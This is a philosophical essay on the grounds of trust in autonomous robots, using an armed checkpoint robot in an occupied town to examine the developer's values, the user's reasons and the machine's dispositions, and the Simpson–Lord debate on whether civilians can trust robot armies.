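# What Should Ground Trust in Autonomous Robots: The Developer's Values, the User's Reasons or the Machine's Dispositions

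## What trust in a robot means and what could ground it

Trust is the attitude a person takes when leaving something that matters in another's care, confident that the other will look after it despite being able to harm it. Moral philosophers wrote little about trust until the 1980s. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which set off much of the present discussion, Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" on the subject. Its examples, like most of those in later work, involve people, such as friends, babysitters, doctors and strangers in a library. Robots complicate the discussion. Taxis now drive without drivers, armies use machines that pick their own route and sometimes their own target, and some of the people whose safety depends on these machines never chose them. To explain what could warrant this dependence, some philosophers point to the values of the people who build the machine,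 some to the reasons of the person who depends on it, and some to how the machine itself is disposed to act.

Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, distinguishes the question of what would justify trust from the question of what causes it. A calm voice and a clean white shell may cause people to trust a robot without making that trust warranted. Here, a ground of trust means a fact or reason that justifies it.

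### A checkpoint in an occupied town

Suppose a foreign army has occupied a town and set up a checkpoint on the road that joins its two halves. An armed patrol robot at the checkpoint reads papers, compares faces with a list, sends people into one lane or another, and can fire on anyone its software classifies as an attacker. The developer is the company that designed and trained the robot, and the deployer is the army, which bought it and posted it there. A soldier stands beside it through each shift and counts on it to spot a bomb in time. A resident who works in a bakery on the far side of town has to pass it twice a day. An insurgent in the town wants the robot to miss a bomb, though it would help the insurgent's cause nearly as much if the robot shot a civilian.

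The resident is not a user of the robot in any ordinary sense. The soldier has had training on it, knows its quirks and can reach the stop switch. The army can read its logs and send it back to the factory. She can do none of this, and nobody asked her whether she wanted it there. Still, whether she gets to work alive depends on what it does. The phrase "user trust" fits the soldier well enough and leaves her out. (The philosophers Simpson and Lord have argued over whether civilians in her position could trust an army of robots at all.)

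Baier's essay describes a similar case. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people may have no choice but to keep buying there, so they still rely on the shop though they no longer trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that people forced to rely on someone they distrust will try to keep that person at as safe a distance as they can. The resident might cross only in good light, keep her hands in view and never run. Counting her crossings would show that she uses the checkpoint steadily, but not whether she does so out of trust.

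A robot's autonomy is a matter of degree. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, notes that thermostats, landmines and self-driving vehicles all activate themselves, yet differ greatly in how much they decide without a human. One line can describe what a landmine will do, but not what the checkpoint robot will do. The robot plans its response from the papers, the face, the speed of the van behind and the orders of the day, and adapts when any of these changes. The developer can state its aims and limits but can't list its acts beforehand.

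In *Trust*, a later pair of lectures, Baier (1991) discussed a mother who would attack, without fail, anyone who endangered her child, and likened her to "a well-programmed robot". One could count on such a mother, but on Baier's view, trusting someone means giving them discretion over how to look after one's good and waiting a while before asking for an account. Confidence in fixed responses to fixed cues falls short of that. The comparison works for robots that run on fixed cues, but a machine that plans has been given something like discretion, at least by the army that deployed it. It is much more doubtful that such a machine has the goodwill with which a trusted person is supposed to use that discretion.

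### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as a relation with three parts: P trusts Q to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom one trusts to water a plant but not to look after a daughter. A few philosophers think "P trusts Q" is more basic, since an infant seems to trust its mother with no particular task in mind. That may be right about infants, but trust in a machine with a job is hard to describe without all three parts. The soldier trusts the robot to find explosives. The resident, if she trusts it with anything, trusts it to hold its fire. The same robot could merit his trust and not hers, because a machine that shoots early is good at protecting soldiers but puts residents at risk. So whether people can trust the robot depends on which people they are and what they are trusting it to do.

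In Baier's own version of the relation, A trusts B with some valued thing C, so B can also fail by going beyond what A entrusted. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has behaved in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive. A robot that followed the resident home each night to keep her safe would fail in the same way.

Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. The philosopher Richard Holton has pointed out that this doesn't require a firm belief that it will, only planning around the supposition. People rely on alarm clocks, shelves and the weather. Trust is usually understood as reliance plus what Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call an "extra factor", and there is a long dispute over what that factor is.

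Baier defines trust as reliance on the other's goodwill. Kant's neighbours set their day by his regular walks. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habit and not on any concern for them. Holton distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the stance of the person who trusts, who treats the other as responsible for their acts and is ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley rejects the appeal to motives. She holds that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it.

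In Hawley's best-known case, as Kelp and Simion (2024) tell it in *Trustworthy AI*, a colleague called John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. After enough days, the others may reasonably rely on the sandwiches and stop making their own. When John brings none one day, they go hungry and are disappointed, but they have no grounds to feel betrayed, because he never owed them lunch. In an earlier version of the case, two colleagues like eating together, one describes what tomorrow's lunch will be, and the other says how much they look forward to it. If that amounts to a commitment, then failing to bring the lunch calls for an apology, even if the record of past lunches is exactly the same as in John's case.

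This gives a test. Imagine that the trustee fails, and ask whether betrayal would be a fitting response or only disappointment. Because the test concerns which response would be fitting, the fact that people get angry at printers is no objection to it. The test is still rough, and betrayal is better treated as a sign of trust than as its definition, because either can occur without the other. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car half expecting misuse, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible, and it would be odd for them to feel betrayed if the car came back with a dent. In a case Hawley noted, Judas betrayed Jesus even though Jesus knew what he would do and so could hardly have trusted him in the matter.

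At the checkpoint the symptom is hard to read. Say the robot has waved the resident through on two hundred mornings and on the next one turns her back for no reason anyone can find. If all she had was a pattern, she is in the position of John's colleagues. If something at that checkpoint owed her passage, then someone or something has let her down, and it matters a good deal whether that was the robot, the army or the company. (A number of philosophers hold that it could never be the robot, because nobody can trust a machine in the first place.)

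### Predicting and expecting as one's due

The lunch case depends on two meanings of "expect". In the 1990s, Martin Hollis distinguished a predictive from a normative sense of trust. We trust something predictively when we rely on it and believe it won't fail us, as a skater trusts the ice. We trust it normatively when we expect something of it as our due, so that its failure would wrong us. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit have a more demanding version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In their version, I make it clear that I am counting on you to do something, and I expect you to treat my reliance as a reason to do it.

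A person can have either kind of expectation without the other. The resident may confidently predict that the robot will let her through, because the bakery supplies the garrison and the army has told the robot to let bakers pass. That prediction depends on the army needing her bakery, and would no longer hold if the army found another baker. Or she may believe that any armed guard owes it to an unarmed woman to spare her life, without knowing whether this one will. A good record supports the prediction, but it takes a promise, a role, a law or a shared moral community to support the belief about what the guard owes her.

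Hawley's account suits the resident's case better than Baier's in one respect. The relevant commitments can come from roles and outside circumstances, even when the person who has them doesn't welcome them. Acting in line with them is enough to be trustworthy, "regardless of motive". The commitment can also be to someone other than the person who trusts, as when a parent trusts a daughter's friend to keep a promise made to the daughter. So the resident would need to find a commitment that covers her, rather than kindness in the robot or the army, and an occupying army does have legal duties toward civilians. It is less clear whether a machine that made no promise can inherit such a commitment by taking the guard's place.

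Commitments also have a known difficulty, and occupation makes it more serious. Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran who was an enlisted man when his ship sank. The rescuers had a duty to save the officers first, even though the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore the rule and felt betrayed when they followed it. If Kirton is right, a guard that met every commitment its army had made could still betray the person in front of it.

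Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party and does not depend on anyone's attitude to that party. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her, perhaps on reasonable evidence, but she was not trustworthy. Prejudice produces the opposite error, where people withhold trust from someone who deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls trust "justified" when it is rational, for instance because the evidence is good, and "well-grounded" when its object is trustworthy. The trust of Alemi's patients may have been justified without being well-grounded. A campaign could raise a town's trust in its checkpoint robot without making that trust either justified or well-grounded.

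### Three candidate grounds

Suppose someone tells the resident that she may trust the robot, and she asks why.

One answer grounds trust in the developers' values. On this view, we can trust the machine because the people who designed and trained it are decent and careful, wanted it to spare civilians, and built it to do so. In its strongest form, which Durán and Pozzi attribute to Margit Sutrop, trust "in" an AI system is really trust in its human designers and developers, and the machine is only the means by which they honor or betray that trust.

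Another answer grounds trust in the reasons of the person who depends on the robot. These are usually called "the user's reasons", though the label fits someone like the resident only loosely, and they are of two kinds. A person may have evidence that relying on the robot will turn out well, such as that it has stood there for a year and hurt nobody who approached slowly. This evidence supports a prediction. A person may also have a claim on the robot that comes from a role or relationship, as a patient has a claim on a doctor. Such a claim supports a normative expectation, and a person can have it on the first morning, before the robot has any record.

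Need alone belongs under neither heading. Berislav Marušić's *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that reliance responds to practical reasons in a way that trust does not. The resident has an excellent practical reason to rely on the robot, since she has to get past it to earn her wages. That reason would be just as good if the robot were dangerous, so it gives her a reason to cross but no ground for trusting the robot.

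The remaining answer grounds trust in the machine's own dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, including conditions that have not yet occurred. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile before anyone drops it. Similarly, the robot may be disposed to hold fire when a child runs at it, even if no child ever has. On Kelp and Simion's account, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and an AI system has something like obligations because its functions determine how it ought to work. If this answer is right, the resident's trust should depend on what the robot would do, and how good the developers were matters only as a clue to that.

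### Disagreement and attack

Two kinds of trouble can undo any of these answers.

In a contested setting, the people a robot affects disagree about which values or aims it should serve. The army wants the checkpoint to stop weapons and record who goes where, while the resident wants to get to work without having her movements recorded. Nobody is attacking the robot, and it may be working perfectly. Her only objection could be that it records her, as the army intends.

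In a hostile setting, someone is trying to make the robot fail or to turn it against the people who depend on it. The insurgent may disguise a van so that the software classifies it as an ambulance, or add the baker's name to the list of wanted people. The soldier and the resident might then both come to harm even if they agree entirely about what the robot should do.

Trust can exist between enemies. Baier observes that soldiers who lay down their arms and raise a white flag trust their enemies not to fire, and that British burglars and police once trusted each other not to carry deadly weapons. In each case the trust concerns a single act, and the parties share very little. The resident of an occupied town needs hardly more than that from the robot.

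An attacker can also manipulate the evidence about a robot without changing the robot itself. Kelp and Simion imagine a prankster who fills the surroundings with false signs that a trustworthy person is untrustworthy. Nobody ought then to trust that person, even though the person is as trustworthy as before. An insurgent could similarly film and edit video to make a robot with a spotless record look untrustworthy, and an occupying army could make a bad robot look trustworthy.

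A proposed ground for trust therefore has to meet three conditions. First, it has to distinguish trust from reliance. A clean safety record alone doesn't do this, because it would justify the same attitude toward a well-made bridge. Second, the person who is asked to trust must be able to get the evidence. The developer's good intentions might be real and fully documented, but in a language the resident doesn't read and in a file the army has classified. Third, the ground has to hold up when interests conflict or when somebody is trying to break it. A year of quiet crossings is fair evidence about quiet crossings, but much weaker evidence about what the robot will do when the army's orders change or when the van behind the resident in the queue belongs to the insurgent.

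## Can civilians trust a robot army? Simpson's argument and Lord's reply

Suppose the resident sees a neighbour carrying sacks of fertiliser into a cellar at night. If she reports it, the army may find a bomb before it goes off on the bakery road. But reporting it may also get her killed, either by the robot, if it mistakes her for a threat as she approaches, or by the insurgents after the army leaves. An army fighting insurgents needs civilians to take such risks because its opponents have few resources and hide among the population. This is why counter-insurgency manuals tell commanders to win "hearts and minds".

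In a 2011 paper on robots, trust and war, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that an army of autonomous robots could not win civilians' trust. Lord replied in 2019 that it might. Both have in mind a force made up almost entirely of robots, because if enough human soldiers served alongside the machines, civilians could trust the soldiers and merely tolerate the machines. Lord also grants, for the sake of argument, that winning hearts and minds helps to win these wars, which some scholars doubt.

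### Simpson's argument

The abstract of Simpson's paper states the conclusion and one reason for it: robots are attractive to send because nobody's life is at risk, and for the same reason they are hard to trust. Lord's reply reports the steps in between, which run roughly like this:

1. To win a counter-insurgency, an army needs civilians to trust it, and their trust has to be both normative and rational.
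2. The most important and wide-ranging form of such trust is the expectation that the trustee will act from a motive that comes from good character.
3. Robots cannot act from a motive of that kind.
4. If they ever could, sending them to war in place of soldiers would bring no moral saving.

So a robot army would be either no use against insurgents or no better, morally, than a human one.

On Simpson's account, the resident's trust is normative only if the guard knows of her reliance and responds to it. Her trust is rational when it makes sense as a decision about what to do. This normally means she should look for good evidence that the guard has the right attitude, though Simpson does not say that trust without such evidence is always irrational. The resident must also believe that the guard is competent, which in this war includes being able to beat the insurgents.

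Simpson's standard for good character is modest. It requires at least a stable disposition to regard certain things as important, plus the competence to act sensibly in light of them. Simpson allows that people can be trustworthy for other reasons, such as long-term self-interest, affection, or a sense of owing something to the other person. But an autonomous checkpoint guard constantly faces situations where nobody can specify beforehand what it will have to do, and Lord concedes that character has the special merit of giving some assurance even then.

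Robots, by contrast, follow rules, and Simpson expects the rules to produce perverse results that we would call failures of judgement in a person. Suppose the checkpoint robot must stop anyone who runs at it, and the resident runs because a wall behind her is coming down. A sensible sentry would see the wall, but the robot may detect only a running figure. Simpson's description of robots as rule-followers has dated since 2011, and Lord pointed out in 2019 that machine-learning systems create their own probabilistic rules. A robot with such a system is less likely to misjudge why she is running, but that does not settle whether the robot has a motive.

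### Could a robot be trustworthy and still expendable?

A "moral saving" is the moral gain from risking a machine instead of a soldier. Simpson thinks this gain would disappear once robots could act from a motive. People could then form relationships with them, care for them and regard them as morally responsible, so sending them to be blown up would be much like sending people.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had already reached Simpson's conclusion, but by way of suffering rather than motive. He asked who should answer for an atrocity that an autonomous weapon commits. As Simpson and Müller (2016) retell the argument in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, people can hold a robot responsible only if they can punish it, and they can punish it only if it can suffer and have its desires frustrated. Such a robot would probably be a full moral agent whose life had value, so sending it in place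 of a person would have no moral advantage.

An engineer might hope to build a robot that has a motive to act morally but cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a future military robot that tells combatants from noncombatants, recognises when people blame it, and revises how it represents a situation to avoid repeating the mistake. The essay calls the state that prompts this revision "machine guilt". The robot would feel no pain, and its moral abilities would cover little beyond the battlefield, so it would not be a moral patient, meaning a being whose own good matters morally. If such a machine is possible, an army could use robots that have sound moral judgement and whose destruction would not harm a moral patient. The essay says these robots are a long way off, but it sees the obstacle as one of engineering, not principle.

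Simpson could answer that what is called machine guilt is only an error signal. The essay partly agrees, since it takes no position on whether the state deserves to be called guilt. The two sides disagree about whether the resident needs a guard who cares about her or only one that reliably stops itself from wronging her. Functional accounts of disposition would count reliable self-correction as enough. People might also grow fond of a robot that feels nothing and grieve when it is destroyed. The moral saving would then seem smaller to them, even though it had not changed.

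Being sensitive to moral considerations doesn't guarantee weighing them well, either. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. In one version that The Gradient considers, the aircraft does this because enemy forces had recently faked a surrender and then opened fire. A human pilot could reason the same way and would be guilty of a war crime. The example is worrying for the resident because it shows that an enemy can corrupt a guard's judgement by giving it bad experiences. An insurgent could turn the guard against her by sending one bomber disguised as a baker.

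Lord handles the dilemma differently, accepting Simpson's link between character and moral standing but looking for kinds of trust that require less than character. To be trusted within one relationship, a robot would need some capacity for loyalty, and so for ranking some actions above others, but not for moral reasoning in general. If moral standing comes in degrees, as some philosophers hold, a robot with this narrow capacity would have less of it than a soldier. Losing one would be worse than losing a truck but not as bad as losing a person. Replacing soldiers with such robots would therefore avoid less moral loss than replacing them with mere tools, though Lord thinks this could still be acceptable.

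### How civilians could know a guard's character

To judge a guard's character, the resident would have to see how he behaves in many situations over a long time and know why, since a man who spares civilians because he fears a court martial is not showing good character. The political theorist Russell Hardin had argued that getting such evidence requires knowing someone well, and Lord adds that it is even harder to get in an army. Soldiers act under orders, their comrades and officers watch them, and they can expect punishment for breaking the rules, so a civilian at a checkpoint can't tell whether their good behaviour comes from character or from these controls.

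Simpson has two replies, both from a 2013 paper. People can rely on the judgement of others, or of institutions to which the trustee belongs. They can also assume ordinary decency where most people are decent and a mistake would not matter much. Lord finds neither of much use in an occupied town. An army may point to the Geneva Conventions or its membership of NATO, but the resident would then need grounds for trusting those, and each covers only part of what she wants to know. Assuming decency is too risky for her, because a mistake could kill her.

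This is a strong point about evidence, but it doesn't give civilians a reason to trust robots. If civilians can't detect good character in soldiers either, it only removes a disadvantage robots seemed to have. Lord thinks civilians could rationally trust soldiers because of the soldiers' own self-interest, and that reason doesn't carry over to robots. On Hardin's view, people are trustworthy toward me when it is in their interest to act in mine, usually because they want our dealings to continue. An army can align a soldier's interests with the resident's because the soldier has a career and fears prison. A robot has no career, so the interest would have to belong to the army that deployed it.

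The army's interest may not last, though. Simpson has listed conditions under which self-interest is a weak basis for trust, including when the relationship is about to end, when nobody is likely to punish a betrayal, and when one betrayal would gain more than staying on good terms ever could. An army three months from withdrawal meets the first of these conditions and perhaps all of them. Self-interest also gives the resident grounds only to predict that the army will take care, not to think she has a right to that care.

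Simpson later put more weight on evidence and less on good character. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) argues that trust takes several forms, and that when what matters is the outcome, it should be based on evidence that the other party will do what they are trusted to do. The trustworthiness looked for in these cases is "thin", which typically means that someone has made a commitment and reliably meets it, for whatever reason. A patient can trust a doctor's professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds her irritating. By that standard, Simpson seems to have demanded too much of the checkpoint guard in the 2011 argument.

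However, the change doesn't obviously make robots eligible for trust. For Simpson, trust is at root reliance on the free cooperation of others, so threats and manipulation can make people reliable without creating trust. It is at least doubtful that a robot cooperates freely. Simpson also says that the more deeply norms of trustworthiness are embedded in a culture, the more often people can rationally keep a starting assumption of trust. Those norms may hardly exist between an occupying army and an occupied town.

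### Whose idea of good character?

Even if the resident could know a soldier's true character, she might not approve of it. Lord cites Robert Egnell's study of Afghanistan, where legitimacy often came from shared identity and culture, and where the foreign coalition's values were "oceans apart" from those of local civilians. A soldier with an excellent character by the standards of his own country could seem shameless or cruel to the townspeople. Lord concludes that trying to win civilians over by making robots trustworthy by their developers' standards may be misguided from the start.

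Simpson's modest description of character seems to avoid this problem, since nearly everyone shares some values. Lord replies that if good character means only holding some stable values and acting sensibly on them, robots meet the standard too, because developers can already program them with a few values and an order of priority. A stricter standard, which requires the values that matter to these particular civilians, may exclude robots, but it may also exclude the foreign soldiers.

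This disagreement can also persist when civilians and soldiers share the same values. Both may prize loyalty, duty and integrity, but an army, as Simpson himself says, puts completing its task above everything else. The resident and the soldier at the checkpoint might list the same values and still disagree about whether to hold a sick child in the queue for another twenty minutes while the robot checks the van.

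Lord also claims that disagreement would probably count for more than overlap, because trust is easier to lose than to gain. This psychological claim is harder to accept, since much depends on what the resident trusts the guard to do. If she trusts it only not to shoot unarmed people, it doesn't need to share her views on marriage or God. Agreement on that one matter counts for a lot, as it does between enemies who honour a white flag. The objection is much stronger when an army wants civilians to trust it to run their town.

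A person of good character may also refuse to do what someone trusts them to do. Lord imagines a civilian who relies on the army to shoot insurgents on sight. A soldier of good character might try to capture them instead, which would let the civilian down. Army leaders might have their own reasons not to want soldiers who think too hard about whether the war is just.

This shows that good character differs from obedience to civilians' wishes, but not that good character is undesirable. One civilian may want insurgents shot on sight, but a neighbour whose name someone has falsely added to the list of wanted people needs a soldier who hesitates. She could be right to trust a decent soldier even though the first civilian could not trust the same soldier to do that killing.

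Lord has another reason to think that the individual guard's character matters little. Soldiers don't choose the campaign's aims or the rules for pursuing them, so most of the choices that could betray civilians are made by the force as a whole and the government behind it. Some of the work of winning people over, such as aid and development, may also go better without soldiers. It might then be enough for civilians not to distrust the guards, or to trust them only in the predictive sense. If so, a robot army could succeed without the kind of trust Simpson meant. That would answer the claim that robots would lose the war, but not the claim that nobody could rationally trust them.

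### A claim that comes from a role

Lord's main alternative to good character comes from the philosopher Zac Cogley. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley argues that relying on someone's goodwill is not the same as trusting them. He imagines Bernie Madoff, the financier who ran the world's largest Ponzi scheme, telling a potential victim that a wonderful deal will collapse without her money. Madoff relies on her goodwill, since he expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, but he doesn't trust her. If she turned him down, he might be disappointed, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

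According to Cogley, Madoff has no entitlement to her goodwill. To trust someone is to believe both that you can count on their goodwill and competence in some domain, because they will be favourably moved by your counting on them, and that you are entitled to that goodwill, because you share a relationship whose norms require it. Friendship, marriage and parenthood are the clearest examples. People feel betrayed, not just disappointed, when they feel that such a relationship has been broken.

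A person can hold one of the two beliefs without the other. Elizabeth Edwards learned that her husband, a candidate for the American presidency, had had an affair. In Cogley's telling, she knows that she is entitled to his faithfulness but isn't at all sure she will get it, and to the extent that she doubts it, she does not trust him. By the same reasoning, a resident who believes she is owed restraint but doubts that she will get it does not trust the guard.

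Cogley's account also sensibly distinguishes an insurgent's reliance on the robot from trust. Suppose he paints a van as an ambulance because he knows the robot spares ambulances. He relies on the robot's restraint, perhaps very confidently, but he is not entitled to it. If the robot fires on the van, his plan fails, but the robot has not betrayed him. An account that treated all confident reliance as trust would have to class him with a real ambulance driver.

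Lord's adaptation is simpler. Lord says I can trust my regular mechanic to fix my car, whatever his general character, because he is competent and has good reason to keep his commitment to me as a tradesman. He knows I am relying on him, we both think he ought to take this into account, and I will feel betrayed if he does a bad job. I need evidence only about how he behaves in his role. Except in relationships such as close friendships, I don't need to know the other person's motives. A bank robber can trust an accomplice on the same basis. To be trusted, a robot guard might then need only to do what civilians may expect of a guard.

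It is a much easier standard to meet, but only because Lord leaves out part of Cogley's account. Cogley discusses a customer whose new shirt comes back from the dry cleaner with a tear in it. She may well be angry, and she may have had a right to expect better, but she would normally not feel betrayed. Cogley distinguishes her expectation from trust because it comes from the cleaner's place in the economic system, whereas the entitlement that matters for trust comes from a personal relationship. The case would be different if she had gone to the same cleaner for years and the two had come to care about each other's lives. Lord's mechanic might meet that condition, if "regular" implies such a relationship, but a guard who waves through nine hundred strangers a day would not.

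Cogley also includes goodwill in the definition of trust, while Lord drops it by saying that the mechanic's motives need not matter. Lord's version is therefore closer to Hawley's commitment account, which may suit the resident better anyway, since she will never be the army's friend. But it can't rely on Cogley's explanation of betrayal.

When an army replaces a sentry with a robot, the army still has the sentry's duties, including restraint toward the resident, and is responsible for the consequences of neglecting them. Simpson and Müller similarly argue that a commander who arms children is responsible for the killings that result, and that the children's partial competence does not excuse him. They say the same about those who deploy nearly autonomous robots. The resident would then have a claim against the army, but she could only predict what the robot would do. Lord accepts this for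 robots of limited ability, which people may go on regarding as tools. But Lord thinks civilians might come to have something like a relationship with more advanced robots, and feel betrayed by them.

The prediction is good only if the perverse results that worried Simpson are rare. Lord expects that they could become rare enough, especially in robots with a narrow job, and that robots might compensate for those that remain. Robots are sturdier than people, so they could risk immobilising an attacker where a frightened soldier would shoot to kill.

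Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that an engineered system ought to have its tolerance level, which depends on the system's costs, its benefits and who bears the risk. A bridge, for example, might have to stand for a hundred years under vehicles of up to five tons. If the builders met a proper standard and the bridge falls in a flood expected once in three centuries, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that some killer robots could meet a fair standard and that armies may then use them. This is consistent with the 2011 argument, because an army could be permitted to deploy a weapon that civilians have no good reason to trust.

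Their other example, the malaria drug Mefloquine, shows how hard the standard would be for the resident to apply. If it is acceptable for one patient in a thousand to hallucinate, one man's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is safe enough. Likewise, she could learn little from one wrongful shooting about whether the robots meet their standard. She would need the figures from every checkpoint, which the army has. And if she died in circumstances that no fair standard required the robot to handle, perhaps nobody would have wronged her. Her attitude to the robot is then much like her attitude to the bridge.

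### Trusting on appearances

Lord's boldest suggestion is that a robot may not need any particular attributes to be trusted, as long as it seems to have them. Cogley allows that someone can trust just by believing that a relationship exists. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that trust may grow out of the emotional bonds people perceive, and that trust between humans works this way too. We trust other people even though we observe only their behaviour, never their motives. Experiments in which people respond socially to quite simple machines give the suggestion some support.

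This gives the resident no reason to trust the robot, though it could well be right about what might happen in the town. Cogley explicitly distinguishes trust from reasonable trust. A person can trust someone just by believing that their relationship entitles him to something, but his trust is reasonable only if he is right about that. An unfaithful man may trust his partner to be faithful and feel betrayed when she isn't, but his trust is unreasonable because he has given up his own claim to her faithfulness.

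The comparison with human minds is weaker than it looks. When a soldier speaks gently to a frightened child, this is some evidence that he would be reluctant to shoot children, because in people such gentleness and reluctance tend to go together. A robot's gentle voice need not be connected to how it chooses targets, since the army can order the voice from one supplier and the targeting software from another.

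Lord leaves the question partly open, saying that whether such trust is rational depends on what counts as valid evidence for a belief. Because military technology is secret and hard to understand, civilians may see no sign of dangerous faults. Given what they know, it may then be rational for them to trust a machine whose faults make trusting it unwise. This can happen, but it is an uncomfortable defence of robot armies because it works best where civilians know least.

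Lord can still use the point against Simpson's claim that robot forces would be ineffective. An army that wants tips about cellars needs people to trust it, but may not care whether they are right to. Unwarranted trust could therefore be enough to win a war for a while, though it may not last. Simpson observes that reliance based on deceit has to stay hidden, because the other person loses the reason to cooperate once they see through it, whereas people who trust each other can say so openly without undermining that trust. Insurgents have every incentive to expose the deceit, and could do so just by showing the town what is behind the robots' gentle voice.

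### What sending robots reveals about the sender

Simpson's other argument concerns the government that sends the robots. Robots are expendable in a way that soldiers are not, so a government that sends them can enter a war more easily. It can also leave more easily, because it has committed less. Simpson thinks civilians will notice this and conclude that they can't count on the government to stay until the war is over. For the resident with her news about the cellar, that risk is as serious as a robot misfiring. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) describes the underlying issue as whether machines will make conflict "costless" in human terms or whether war will still require human sacrifice.

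Economists would call this a signalling problem, in which an act reveals something about a person because only some kinds of people would be willing to do it. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and neither Simpson nor Lord uses any. Suppose there are two kinds of government. A committed one values success in the war at 10, and an uncommitted one values it at 4. Sending people subtracts 6 from that value, sending robots subtracts 2, and staying at home is worth 0. The resident can't tell which kind she is dealing with, and at first thinks the two are equally likely.

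| | Sends people | Sends robots |
|---|---|---|
| Committed government | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Uncommitted government | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

If governments have only people to send, only a committed government goes to war, so a resident who sees soldiers arrive can be sure that their government is committed. If governments have only robots to send, both kinds go to war, so the arrival of robots leaves her estimate that the government is committed at 50%. If a government can choose, even a committed one does better with robots (8, against 4 with soldiers), so she never sees the soldiers whose arrival would have shown her that it was committed.

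So far the model shows only that the resident learns nothing about the government's commitment, which is weaker than Simpson's conclusion that she learns it is uncommitted. To get Simpson's conclusion, a committed government must have a reason to send soldiers when it could send robots. The importance of hearts and minds could supply one. Suppose the war succeeds for certain if civilians believe the government is committed, and succeeds 55% of the time if they don't. Soldiers who inspire that belief are still worth 4 to the committed government, while robots that fail to inspire it are worth only 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, so it sends soldiers. The uncommitted government gets 2.2 − 2 = 0.2 from robots and would lose 2 by sending soldiers, so it sends robots. The resident can then infer from seeing robots that the government is uncommitted. Simpson's argument therefore works best if civilian trust matters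 as much to victory as Simpson says it does.

In either version, cheap robots lead a government to intervene where it would otherwise have stayed out. Simpson is therefore glad that robot armies would fail, because a war that requires sacrifice is more likely to be a last resort.

Lord doubts that civilians would read the signal this way. They might not be able to tell robots from soldiers if the robots were heavily armoured or came to look and behave like people. That would help a committed government only until people in the town heard that such robots existed. Even real soldiers would then no longer prove a government's commitment, because any government could pass off cheaper robots as soldiers. Lord's more promising suggestion is that if robots were better than soldiers at some parts of the job, such as telling a bomb from a bag of flour, civilians might take a refusal to send them as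 a sign that the government didn't care about their safety. Lord thinks that only empirical work could settle how people would react, and mentions a list of as many as fifty factors that affect or go along with trust. Sparrow has likewise said, in a discussion that the US Department of Defense published, that AI's implications for winning hearts and minds are not straightforward.

Lord's best reply is that a robot force could be a sign of a long stay, because soldiers' deaths create pressure at home to withdraw and the loss of robots mostly doesn't. Suppose that in the model a second year costs 12 with soldiers and 3 with robots. Success is still worth 10 to the committed government and 4 to the uncommitted one, and the first year's costs can't be recovered. The committed government would now lose 2 by keeping its soldiers there, so it brings them home, however sincere it was when it sent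 them. With robots it gains 7 by staying. The uncommitted government also stays if it sent robots, because it gains 1.

The resident who saw soldiers arrive was right that their government was committed, but a year later the soldiers have left and she is alone with the insurgents. If she saw robots arrive instead, she still doesn't know what kind of government sent them, but a year later they are still at the checkpoint. She needed protection before she could report the cellar, so Lord's argument seems stronger on this point, provided that the robots protect her at all and that they stay cheap.

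If the insurgents destroy enough robots to raise the cost of staying for a year from 3 to 5, the committed government still gains 5 and stays, while the uncommitted one would lose 1 and leaves. The resident doesn't find out which kind of government she told about the cellar until then.

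## The machine's own dispositions as the ground

The good character that Simpson wanted in a guard is one kind of disposition. A machine might have a simpler kind, such as a stable tendency to hold fire whenever it can't tell a phone from a grenade. If the resident knew that the checkpoint robot had this stable tendency, she might not need to know whether it had motives. But she would have to learn about the tendency, and a soldier who works beside the robot every day may find that nearly as hard as she does.

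### Knowing what a machine will do and knowing why

A soldier wants to know that his rifle will fire when he pulls the trigger. He can learn this at the range, and the explanation of why it fires is purely mechanical. He needs to know more about the woman next to him on patrol. Training could not have covered every situation they will meet, so he has to know what she cares about to predict what she will do if an alley that should be empty is full of children.

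Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that an autonomous weapon fits neither case. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk on the same subject, Roff and Danks call the attitude to the rifle "thin" trust and the attitude to the comrade "thick" trust. Thin trust requires only that the trustee be predictable and reliable in known contexts, so it is enough to know what the trustee will do. Thick trust extends to new contexts, and for that one has to know why the trustee acts as it does. (Simpson's "thin" trustworthiness is something else.)

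Roff and Danks consider weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator, respond to changes in context and plan beyond the immediate goal. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar situation, so a soldier can't trust it the way he trusts his rifle. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so he can't easily understand it the way he understands his comrade. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future and under the training and doctrine that armies had when the paper was written.

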